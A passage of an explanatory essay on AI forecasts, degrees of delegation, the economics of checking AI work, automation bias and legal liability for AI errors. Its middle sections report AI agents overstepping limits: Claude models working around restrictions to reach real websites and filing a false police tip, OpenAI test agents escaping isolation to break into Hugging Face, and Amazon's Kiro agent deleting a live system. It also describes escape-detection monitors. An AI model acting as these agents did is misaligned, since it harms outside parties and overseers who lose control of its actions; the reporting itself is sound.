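It would be unfair to score every detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says the group tried to get the main points right and filled in specifics that it knew were individually unlikely. The year in the title was closer to the writers' single most likely year than to their median, the year by which they thought the outcome had an even chance. If someone gives a 20% chance to 2027 and 10% to each of the next eight years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* criticizes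 several newspapers for comparing the old most likely date with a new median and so misreporting how far the forecast had moved.

Anthropic predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this will prove wrong by the middle of that year. The same post expected that AI would by then complete a full day's research engineering more often than not. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks, so even this more modest forecast may be too optimistic.

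Recent forecasts that underestimated AI progress mostly concerned work with checkable answers, while those that overestimated it mostly concerned entire jobs or the economy. Test results are therefore an unreliable guide to how wrong a forecast about jobs or the economy will be. A forecaster who underestimated progress in mathematics and responds by predicting earlier automation of all office work may then overestimate how soon that automation will happen.

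### Changes of mind

Individual forecasters have changed their predicted dates for AGI a great deal. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) compares repeated forecasts by the same people, since a group's average can shift because different people answer. Most moved to earlier dates during 2023 and 2024, then to later dates during 2025. Everyone in the comparison who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. The dates are only roughly comparable because definitions of AGI varied, sometimes between forecasts by the same person.

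Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also lowered his forecast and then raised it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he roughly halved his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research within three years. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he later raised his estimate for the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

The AI Futures Project has a milestone called the automated coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), project leader Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new measurements and results from newer models. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

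Good forecasters should revise their forecasts when they see new evidence, but they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because then they should already have made it. Two reversals in three years don't show that anyone broke this rule, but they do show how much a forecast date can depend on the latest few models, so such dates are a poor basis for confidence about the 2040s.

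### Direction, pace and end point

Forecasters agree far more about the direction of change. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity, including a 24% chance of an impact like that of agriculture and 11% for one like the rise of humans. Superforecasters put the chance of matching or exceeding electricity at about 66%. Among people who answered both the 2025 survey and this one, the average rating rose, by about twice as much for superforecasters as for experts.

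Even Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to automate the economy and make it grow explosively. They disagree with Kokotajlo mainly about pace, and part of that disagreement comes from definitions. A company could reach the automated-coder milestone in 2028 while many remote jobs still needed people in 2045, so both forecasts could be right. But definitions don't explain the whole gap, because in *AI Timelines* Kokotajlo and Erdil answered the same question about remote jobs and gave medians of 4 and 40 years.

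The end point is even less certain. The panel's median answers imply a 20% chance that most members still won't agree by 2100 that AGI exists. TecnoAndroid reports that in Anthropic's comparison, between 19% and 40% of US adults, depending on the task, thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of the company's staff. Genewein and colleagues think progress is unlikely to plateau near human level, at least for groups of AI systems, because developers can copy software and run it faster in ways that are impossible with people. They are much less sure where progress would stop.

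Even if AI capabilities stopped improving, today's capabilities would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the computing cost of a given AI task at least fourfold each year, even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

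## How capability turns into delegation

Step 4 of the argument is that people will hand machines more consequential tasks as the machines get better and cheaper. They can delegate very little of a task or nearly all of it. A tax accountant might only ask an AI system whether a client can deduct a home office, or might let the system file returns overnight.

### Four degrees of delegation

| Degree | In a tax office | What the accountant knows | What the accountant controls |
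|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system answers a question about home offices | The client's case, the answer and anything the accountant looks up | Every decision and action |
| Draft for approval | The system prepares a return and the accountant signs it | The finished return, but perhaps not where each figure came from | Whether the return goes out, and any changes to it |
| Action under supervision | The system files returns while the accountant watches a log | Whatever the log shows, often just after it has happened | Stopping the system and correcting whatever is still reversible |
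| Action alone | The system files returns and nobody looks | The instructions, and any mistakes that come to light later | The instructions, the system's access and whether to go on using it |

When people delegate a task, they tend to lose knowledge of the details before they lose control of the result. An accountant who is asked to sign a machine's draft can still refuse, but hasn't gone through the receipts and may not notice that one is missing.

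Engineers have sorted automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs all the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer can only read the logs or press an emergency off switch.

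Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every step, and a much weaker one can run unattended if it only does calculations. So a benchmark score doesn't show how much autonomy an agent has. They propose measuring the least help an agent needs from a user to reach a chosen success rate. An outside body could then certify the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may run.

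Two levels can differ less than they seem to, because an approval step protects people only if the approver would sometimes say no. Suppose one agent can earn money online by itself and another needs its user to click "approve" first. Feng and colleagues point out that the two carry similar risks.

### When checking pays

Suppose an accountant costs $400 per return and makes a serious mistake in 5% of them. An AI system costs $20 and makes one in 10%. For another $60, an accountant can check the system's return and catch 70% of its mistakes, which leaves mistakes in 3% of returns. If each uncaught mistake does H dollars of harm, the expected costs per return are

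Person: 400 + 0.05H

AI, unchecked: 20 + 0.10H

AI, checked: 80 + 0.03H

| Harm per uncaught mistake | Person | AI, unchecked | AI, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $425 | $70 | $95 |
| $2,000 | $500 | $220 | $140 |
| $10,000 | $900 | $1,020 | $380 |

The check prevents an average of 0.07H in harm, so it is worth $60 once H passes about $857. Below that, unchecked use is cheapest. The accountant working alone is never cheapest, because the checked system costs less and makes fewer mistakes. If checking were impossible, the accountant would be the better choice when H is above $7,600.

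Checking an AI system's work becomes less worthwhile as the system improves. If the system made mistakes in only 5% of returns, a check would be worth its cost only when a mistake did more than about $1,700 of harm. At 1%, the threshold would be about $8,600. A firm that minimises its costs will therefore move from approving drafts to letting the system act alone, without anyone deciding on principle that it should.

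The result also depends on who bears the harm. Suppose a mistake costs $5,000 and the client pays all of it. The firm then compares only its own costs, $20 without the check and $80 with it. Skipping the check saves the firm $60 and costs the client $350 on average. The firm might check anyway to keep its clients, or because the law would make it pay for the mistake. If the mistake harms someone who isn't a client, the firm has no business from that person to lose.

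### Higher reliability, shorter tasks

A firm that needs fewer mistakes can delegate shorter tasks. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple model of how much shorter. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. The chance of success then falls with task length in the way a radioactive sample decays with time, and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life:

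P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a person would need for the task and h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. One would expect this if long tasks consist of many steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole task.

By Ord's formula, a model with the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 8.7 hours, 90% on tasks of about four hours, and 99% on tasks of about 23 minutes.

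The formula predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but the measured ratio is about a fifth. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the formula gives an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, while METR measured about 1 hour 10 minutes. Part of the shortfall comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks, which distort the fitted curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon rose to just over two hours.

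Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The values for AI models clustered around 0.6, and people came out lower still, at 0.37. The horizon at any success rate p is then

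h × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

When k is 1, this reduces to the half-life model. The table applies three curves to a 27-hour horizon. The middle row uses METR's S-shaped curve with the measured ratio of one fifth.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| METR's S-shaped curve | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds |

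In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord finds that the Weibull curve and METR's curve give time horizons that differ 20-fold at a 99% success rate. METR's data can't settle which curve is right, and Ord concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain. Much useful work needs a success rate of at least 99%, so an employer can't learn from METR's tests whether to delegate a 20-minute job or only a one-minute job.

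If an agent's failure rate really fell during a task, a supervisor could watch the first hour closely and the rest less closely. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't establish such a fall. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and that the failure rate for each kind is constant. Overall, the agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks, 56% of two-hour tasks and 47% of three-hour tasks. The risk of failure seems to fall from 28% in the first hour to 22% in the second and 16% in the third, but only because the long tasks that succeed are mostly easy ones.

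Running the same task several times gives some information about whether the failure rate really falls. If two runs nearly always end the same way, tasks differ a lot in difficulty, which can explain the apparent decline. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found evidence against a falling failure rate for the five leading models in an older release of the data. The result rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in the newer release it depends on how METR obtained the human times. So a supervisor has no good reason yet to watch a machine less closely after a successful first hour.

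High reliability may be close if horizons at every success rate keep doubling every 3.6 months. The 99% horizon would then reach 27 hours in about 22 months under the half-life model, or in about three years under the Weibull curve.

### Delegation so far

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Neither survey measures how much work people delegate to AI. A shop manager who asks a chatbot to reword an email and an engineer running a dozen agents both count as users.

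In May 2026 the newsletter fasterplease, in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, doubted that a record time horizon alone would persuade companies to hand over control. AI developers have handed over much more than most companies. Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review the code instead of writing it line by line, so much of this is the second degree of delegation rather than the fourth. Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though both figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

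OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. People still mostly decide what to try. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining specialists said they had worked out some ideas with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

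### Two medical studies

Medicine has some of the best evidence on delegation, because researchers can assign patients at random. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, half had ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the others, software rated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. Most of these mammograms then went to one radiologist each, and those with the highest risk went to two.

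Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

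A radiologist read every image, so the software only gave advice on detecting cancer. But its risk score determined whether a second radiologist would also read the image, and delegating that one decision reduced the workload.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a test of a much broader ability, diagnosing simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, reached the right diagnosis on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

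These gaps are far larger than the one in Sweden, but they are a weaker reason to delegate. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and a generalist would normally refer the hardest cases to a specialist. Microsoft also compared the system with doctors, while a hospital is more likely to ask how doctors perform with and without the system. The Swedish trial tested this for mammography, including how radiologists respond when the software is wrong.

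### Why supervision weakens

In the tax example, the accountant always catches 70% of the system's mistakes. A real checker may catch fewer, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own judgement would have been better.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

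A good product would make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40 cases, so these figures may not carry over to a hospital. Rarer mistakes could be harder to catch, because a checker who almost never finds one has less reason to look carefully. The experiment is also compatible with the Swedish result, because good advice can raise average performance while making people more likely to repeat the errors it contains.

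If the accountant caught only 20% of mistakes instead of 70%, the check would be worth paying for only when a mistake would cause more than $3,000 of harm, and 8% of returns would still contain a mistake. Above about $10,700 of harm, the firm would do better to have the accountant prepare the return from scratch. In this example, the checked system is more accurate than the accountant only if the check catches more than half of the system's mistakes.

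People who check a machine's work can also lose the skill they need to do it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused part of the fall. The same problem develops more slowly when people never acquire the skill. A trainee accountant who has only approved drafts will not have prepared enough returns to recognise a wrong one.

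The third problem is volume. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, about 11 times as much as before. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. A researcher who spent all eight hours of a workday reviewing would have less than 11 minutes for each hour of agent work, and agents do far more in an hour than people do.

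Companies respond by using software to monitor their models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes an automated search for cases in which models had reached the open internet during tests. At a minute per transcript, one person would need about 4,000 working years to read them all. Automated monitors make supervision possible at this scale, but using them also delegates more to machines, because people then learn only about what the monitors flag.

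### Claude on real websites

Anthropic began that search after discovering that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July 2026. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to The Next Web, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, so the people in charge were mistaken about what the agent could reach and had passed that mistake on to it.

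Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one remedy, a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test, or for unexpected internet access, and blocks the action before it happens. It then ends the task and alerts a person.

In October Anthropic published a broader account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during both tests and the company's everyday internal work. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

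In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* cover the reaction of the police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Even an agent running on Haiku, Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, could send a false report to the police, because it had access to a live website and nobody was watching closely enough to notice. The people responsible for the agent could have corrected the record with one message, but for two months they didn't know it needed correcting.

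### If models stopped improving

Delegation would probably keep growing for years even if AI capabilities stopped improving tomorrow. Three quarters of US businesses don't use AI yet, and most employees who use it don't use it daily. Hospitals would still be working through approvals and training, and falling computing costs would make more tasks worth delegating.

Organisations usually have to change how they work before a new technology is much use to them. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, as the economic historian Paul David recounts in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). They took roughly another two decades to reach half. Many of the gains came only when owners redesigned factories originally laid out around a single steam engine. Software spreads faster than motors,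 but a company still has to decide who checks an AI agent's work, which records the agent can open and what happens when it gets something wrong.

Firms also need time to establish that a system is reliable. To be 95% confident that it makes serious mistakes in fewer than 1% of tax returns, a firm needs about 300 returns in a row without a serious mistake. For 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. A small office that files ten returns a week would take more than six months to reach 300, and some mistakes stay hidden until the tax authority audits the client years later. With each new model, the firm has to restart the count, at least in part. If progress halted, firms could build longer records with the same system, which might speed up some delegation.

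Delegation can also shrink, as it did when companies gave up their expert systems. A few serious accidents could make companies withdraw permissions they had granted. If models stopped improving, delegation would also stop growing once people had handed over all the work that existing models do well enough. By the tax office arithmetic, people would keep the tasks in which mistakes are expensive and checking catches few of them, provided that whoever decides whether to delegate also pays for the mistakes.

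## Who is legally liable when a delegated task goes wrong

A firm is more likely to check a machine's work if it would have to pay for the mistakes. Courts mostly decide who pays using rules they developed for careless people and faulty goods.

Suppose an American pharmacy chain lets an AI agent handle repeat prescriptions without employee review. A doctor halves Ana's dose of blood thinner, but the agent overlooks the change. She has a serious bleed that costs her $60,000 in treatment and lost wages. The chain bought the agent from a software company, which built it on another company's frontier model.

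| Route | Whom Ana would sue | What she must prove | What the agent makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The pharmacy, the software company or the model's developer | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm caused by that failure | Showing which precaution was missing and that it would have helped |
| Product liability | The software company or the model's developer | A defect, and harm caused by it | Showing that a system that is nearly always right is defective |
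| An employer's or principal's liability | The pharmacy | A wrong by someone acting for the pharmacy | Finding a person who did something wrong |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | Whoever carried on the activity | Harm caused by an activity that the law treats as unusually dangerous | Persuading a court that using the software is such an activity |

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) observe in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* that all these rules assume some control over events, but nobody involved with a complex technology controls all of it. Developers can't foresee every use, and users can't change the design. As a result, no one may be liable, the wrong person may be, or several companies may escape liability by blaming each other. Ana could easily face the last problem, because there are three companies she might try to hold liable.

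### Negligence and the airline chatbot

A pharmacy owes its patients a duty of care. Ana can argue that a reasonable pharmacy would have had a pharmacist check every changed dose, and that a pharmacist would probably have noticed the mistake. She doesn't have to explain why a neural network overlooked the doctor's note.

Suing the model's developer is much harder. Ana would have to show what the company should have done differently in training, and the company holds most of the evidence. A model can also answer the same request differently on different runs, so it is hard to prove that better training would have prevented this error.

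The best-known negligence ruling on a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. But a page linked in the chatbot's answer explained that the airline didn't accept applications after travel.

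Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that reasonable reliance on it had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

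Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal still found the airline careless. A company that gives no evidence about its system may therefore lose. But small-claims rulings like this don't bind other courts, and the airline's defence was weak because it relied on contract terms it never produced. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, add that victims of AI errors rarely have, as Moffatt did, one clear loss with one cause and a suitable tribunal to hear the claim.

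### Benavides v. Tesla

In American product liability, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, like a crack in one brake disc. A model's failure to notice a note has no obvious equivalent, so Ana would claim defective design or failure to warn. Many states would require her to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. She could point to a simple program that stops any order whose dose differs from the doctor's latest note, so she wouldn't have to explain the model.

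A fatal crash in Florida shows how such claims work when a person was supposed to be supervising. According to *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), a pretrial ruling by the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla on a country road in April 2019 with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He pressed the accelerator, which took the car from 45 to 62 miles per hour, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but gave no warning and didn't brake. It hit the parked vehicle, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

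McGee admitted that driving safely was his job, but said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, and he often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive. Tesla recorded this but didn't significantly restrict his use of the system.

The judge dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury consider the design and warning claims. A jury could find the design defective because drivers could switch Autopilot on where it wasn't built to work, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that the warning claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual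 on the car's touchscreen.

In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists what Tesla owes: $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in total losses. Tesla had reportedly refused to settle for $60 million.

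The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and in its November filing it blames the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeal court to overturn the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation (凤凰网科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). If that limit were based only on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million.

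If the verdict stands, a maker can't count on the user's duty to supervise when its own data show that the user isn't supervising. Companies that sell AI agents should therefore worry about their records, which may include similar data, such as logs of a customer approving every action within a second.

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It lists software as a product, and its introductory text treats AI developers as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

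A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts have to consider how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that arose after the sale, unless the cause was software or a missing safety update within its control. An AI company that keeps updating its product can therefore still be liable for defects that arise after the sale.

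If Ana lived in Lyon and sued under the directive, she would still have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. But the rules would help her in four ways.

1. Once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it knows. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
2. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
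3. When a defect is established and the harm is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would probably fail against Ana, because developers have known for years that models overlook details in documents, even though nobody can predict everything a neural network will do.

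The directive also differs from the Florida court on shared fault, because it doesn't let a third party's carelessness reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. In a case like Benavides, the carmaker would owe the victims full compensation and have to recover the driver's share from him.

Only individuals can claim, however, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or damage to data that they don't use for work at all. A company whose database an agent deletes gets nothing under these rules, and neither does an applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including some that fall outside the product rules. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so these claimants depend on each country's ordinary law.

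### Employers, agents and Mobley v. Workday

If a human pharmacist had misread the doctor's note, Ana could have claimed compensation from the pharmacy chain as the pharmacist's employer, even if its managers had done nothing wrong. But software can't commit a legal wrong, and courts don't treat it as an employee. Ana lost her easiest claim when the chain replaced the pharmacist with an AI agent, and she now has to show that the chain itself was careless.

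A court could avoid this result by treating the agent's mistake as the chain's own, much as the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website. But even that tribunal still asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care.

Another possibility is the law of agency, in which an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, called the principal. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied this idea to a company that sells hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m.

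The relevant discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents. Workday argued that they did not cover it because it only supplies software, but Judge Rita Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent, because employers had handed it their traditional job of rejecting applicants. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes the court's reasoning that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" rather than mechanically applying the employers' criteria. A seller is therefore more likely to count as an agent when its product exercises more judgement.

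Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever anyone intended. The software's opacity is less of an obstacle to this kind of claim, because Mobley can use statistics about who gets rejected without proving why the software rejected them.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-related part of the case (Reuters, published in French by Boursorama as *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*). In November 2026 Workday asked Lin to stop the case from proceeding as a class action, arguing that no common evidence shows it made hiring decisions for its customers and that most of them never used one of the three disputed features. Lin will hold a hearing in March. Workday also maintains that customers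 keep full control of hiring (ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*). If the evidence supports that, the agency claim becomes much weaker and each employer the more natural defendant.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Outside product law, strict liability mostly covers activities that remain dangerous however carefully people do them, such as blasting with explosives. Ana could hardly use it, because filling prescriptions is an everyday business. Testing whether AI agents can break into computers is more likely to qualify.

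OpenAI was running such a test in July 2026 when its agents left an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED, the company had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI didn't notice until well afterward, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

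California sued OpenAI on 16 November. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds. One is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents into other organisations' systems. The other is that its testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something harmful to a community or a considerable number of people. The state isn't claiming strict liability or seeking compensation on Hugging Face's behalf.

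The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. By the state's count, OpenAI has reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run. A court might count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more than the fines.

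California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*), while Hugging Face's chief executive said it felt "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Both descriptions could be accurate. In a negligence case, a court would usually ask whether this general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact sequence of events was. OpenAI had warned about cyberattacks by AI for nearly a decade, so it would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected one.

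OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has faced the same problem, and says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations. The first ruling on strict liability may come from Florida, which included a strict liability claim in a broader suit over ChatGPT in June (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

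If Hugging Face itself sued in California, defendants who developed, modified or used the AI system could not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. A state law, AB 316, has barred that defence since January 2026. Defendants could still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. Hugging Face would therefore still have to prove nearly everything it would have had to prove before AB 316.

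### Laws about the person in charge

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as hiring software and some medical devices, so that people can oversee them. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, override that output and stop the system. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

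Once the duty applies, it could help victims in court, because the product directive presumes a defect if a developer breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm. Someone injured by a medical device that gave its operator no practical way to intervene might not have to prove anything else about the design.

Oversight rules can also protect companies more than victims. Medsker and Virmani argue that a required review step often shields a company from liability, because the company can blame whoever approved the action. They think real oversight requires enough information, enough time and the technical power to say no. In December 2025 Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted and rebuilt a live system instead of repairing a fault in it, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Those permissions were a mistake, but it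 was arguably also a mistake to design the system so that the agent could do so much damage without requiring approval.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how an authorised car drives while it is driving itself. A government-approved company is responsible for the car's behaviour, and cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If someone is injured, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

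This scheme would not protect McGee, because his Tesla needed constant supervision. But the Act also makes it an offence to market such a car in a way that suggests it can drive itself. An American safety regulator complained that the name "Autopilot" suggests this, according to the pretrial ruling in Benavides.

### How better machines change what counts as careless

Negligence law asks what a reasonable person would have done, and the answer changes with the available technology. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with no attendant aboard. A precaution is owed when

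B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. A precaution that only reduces the risk is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

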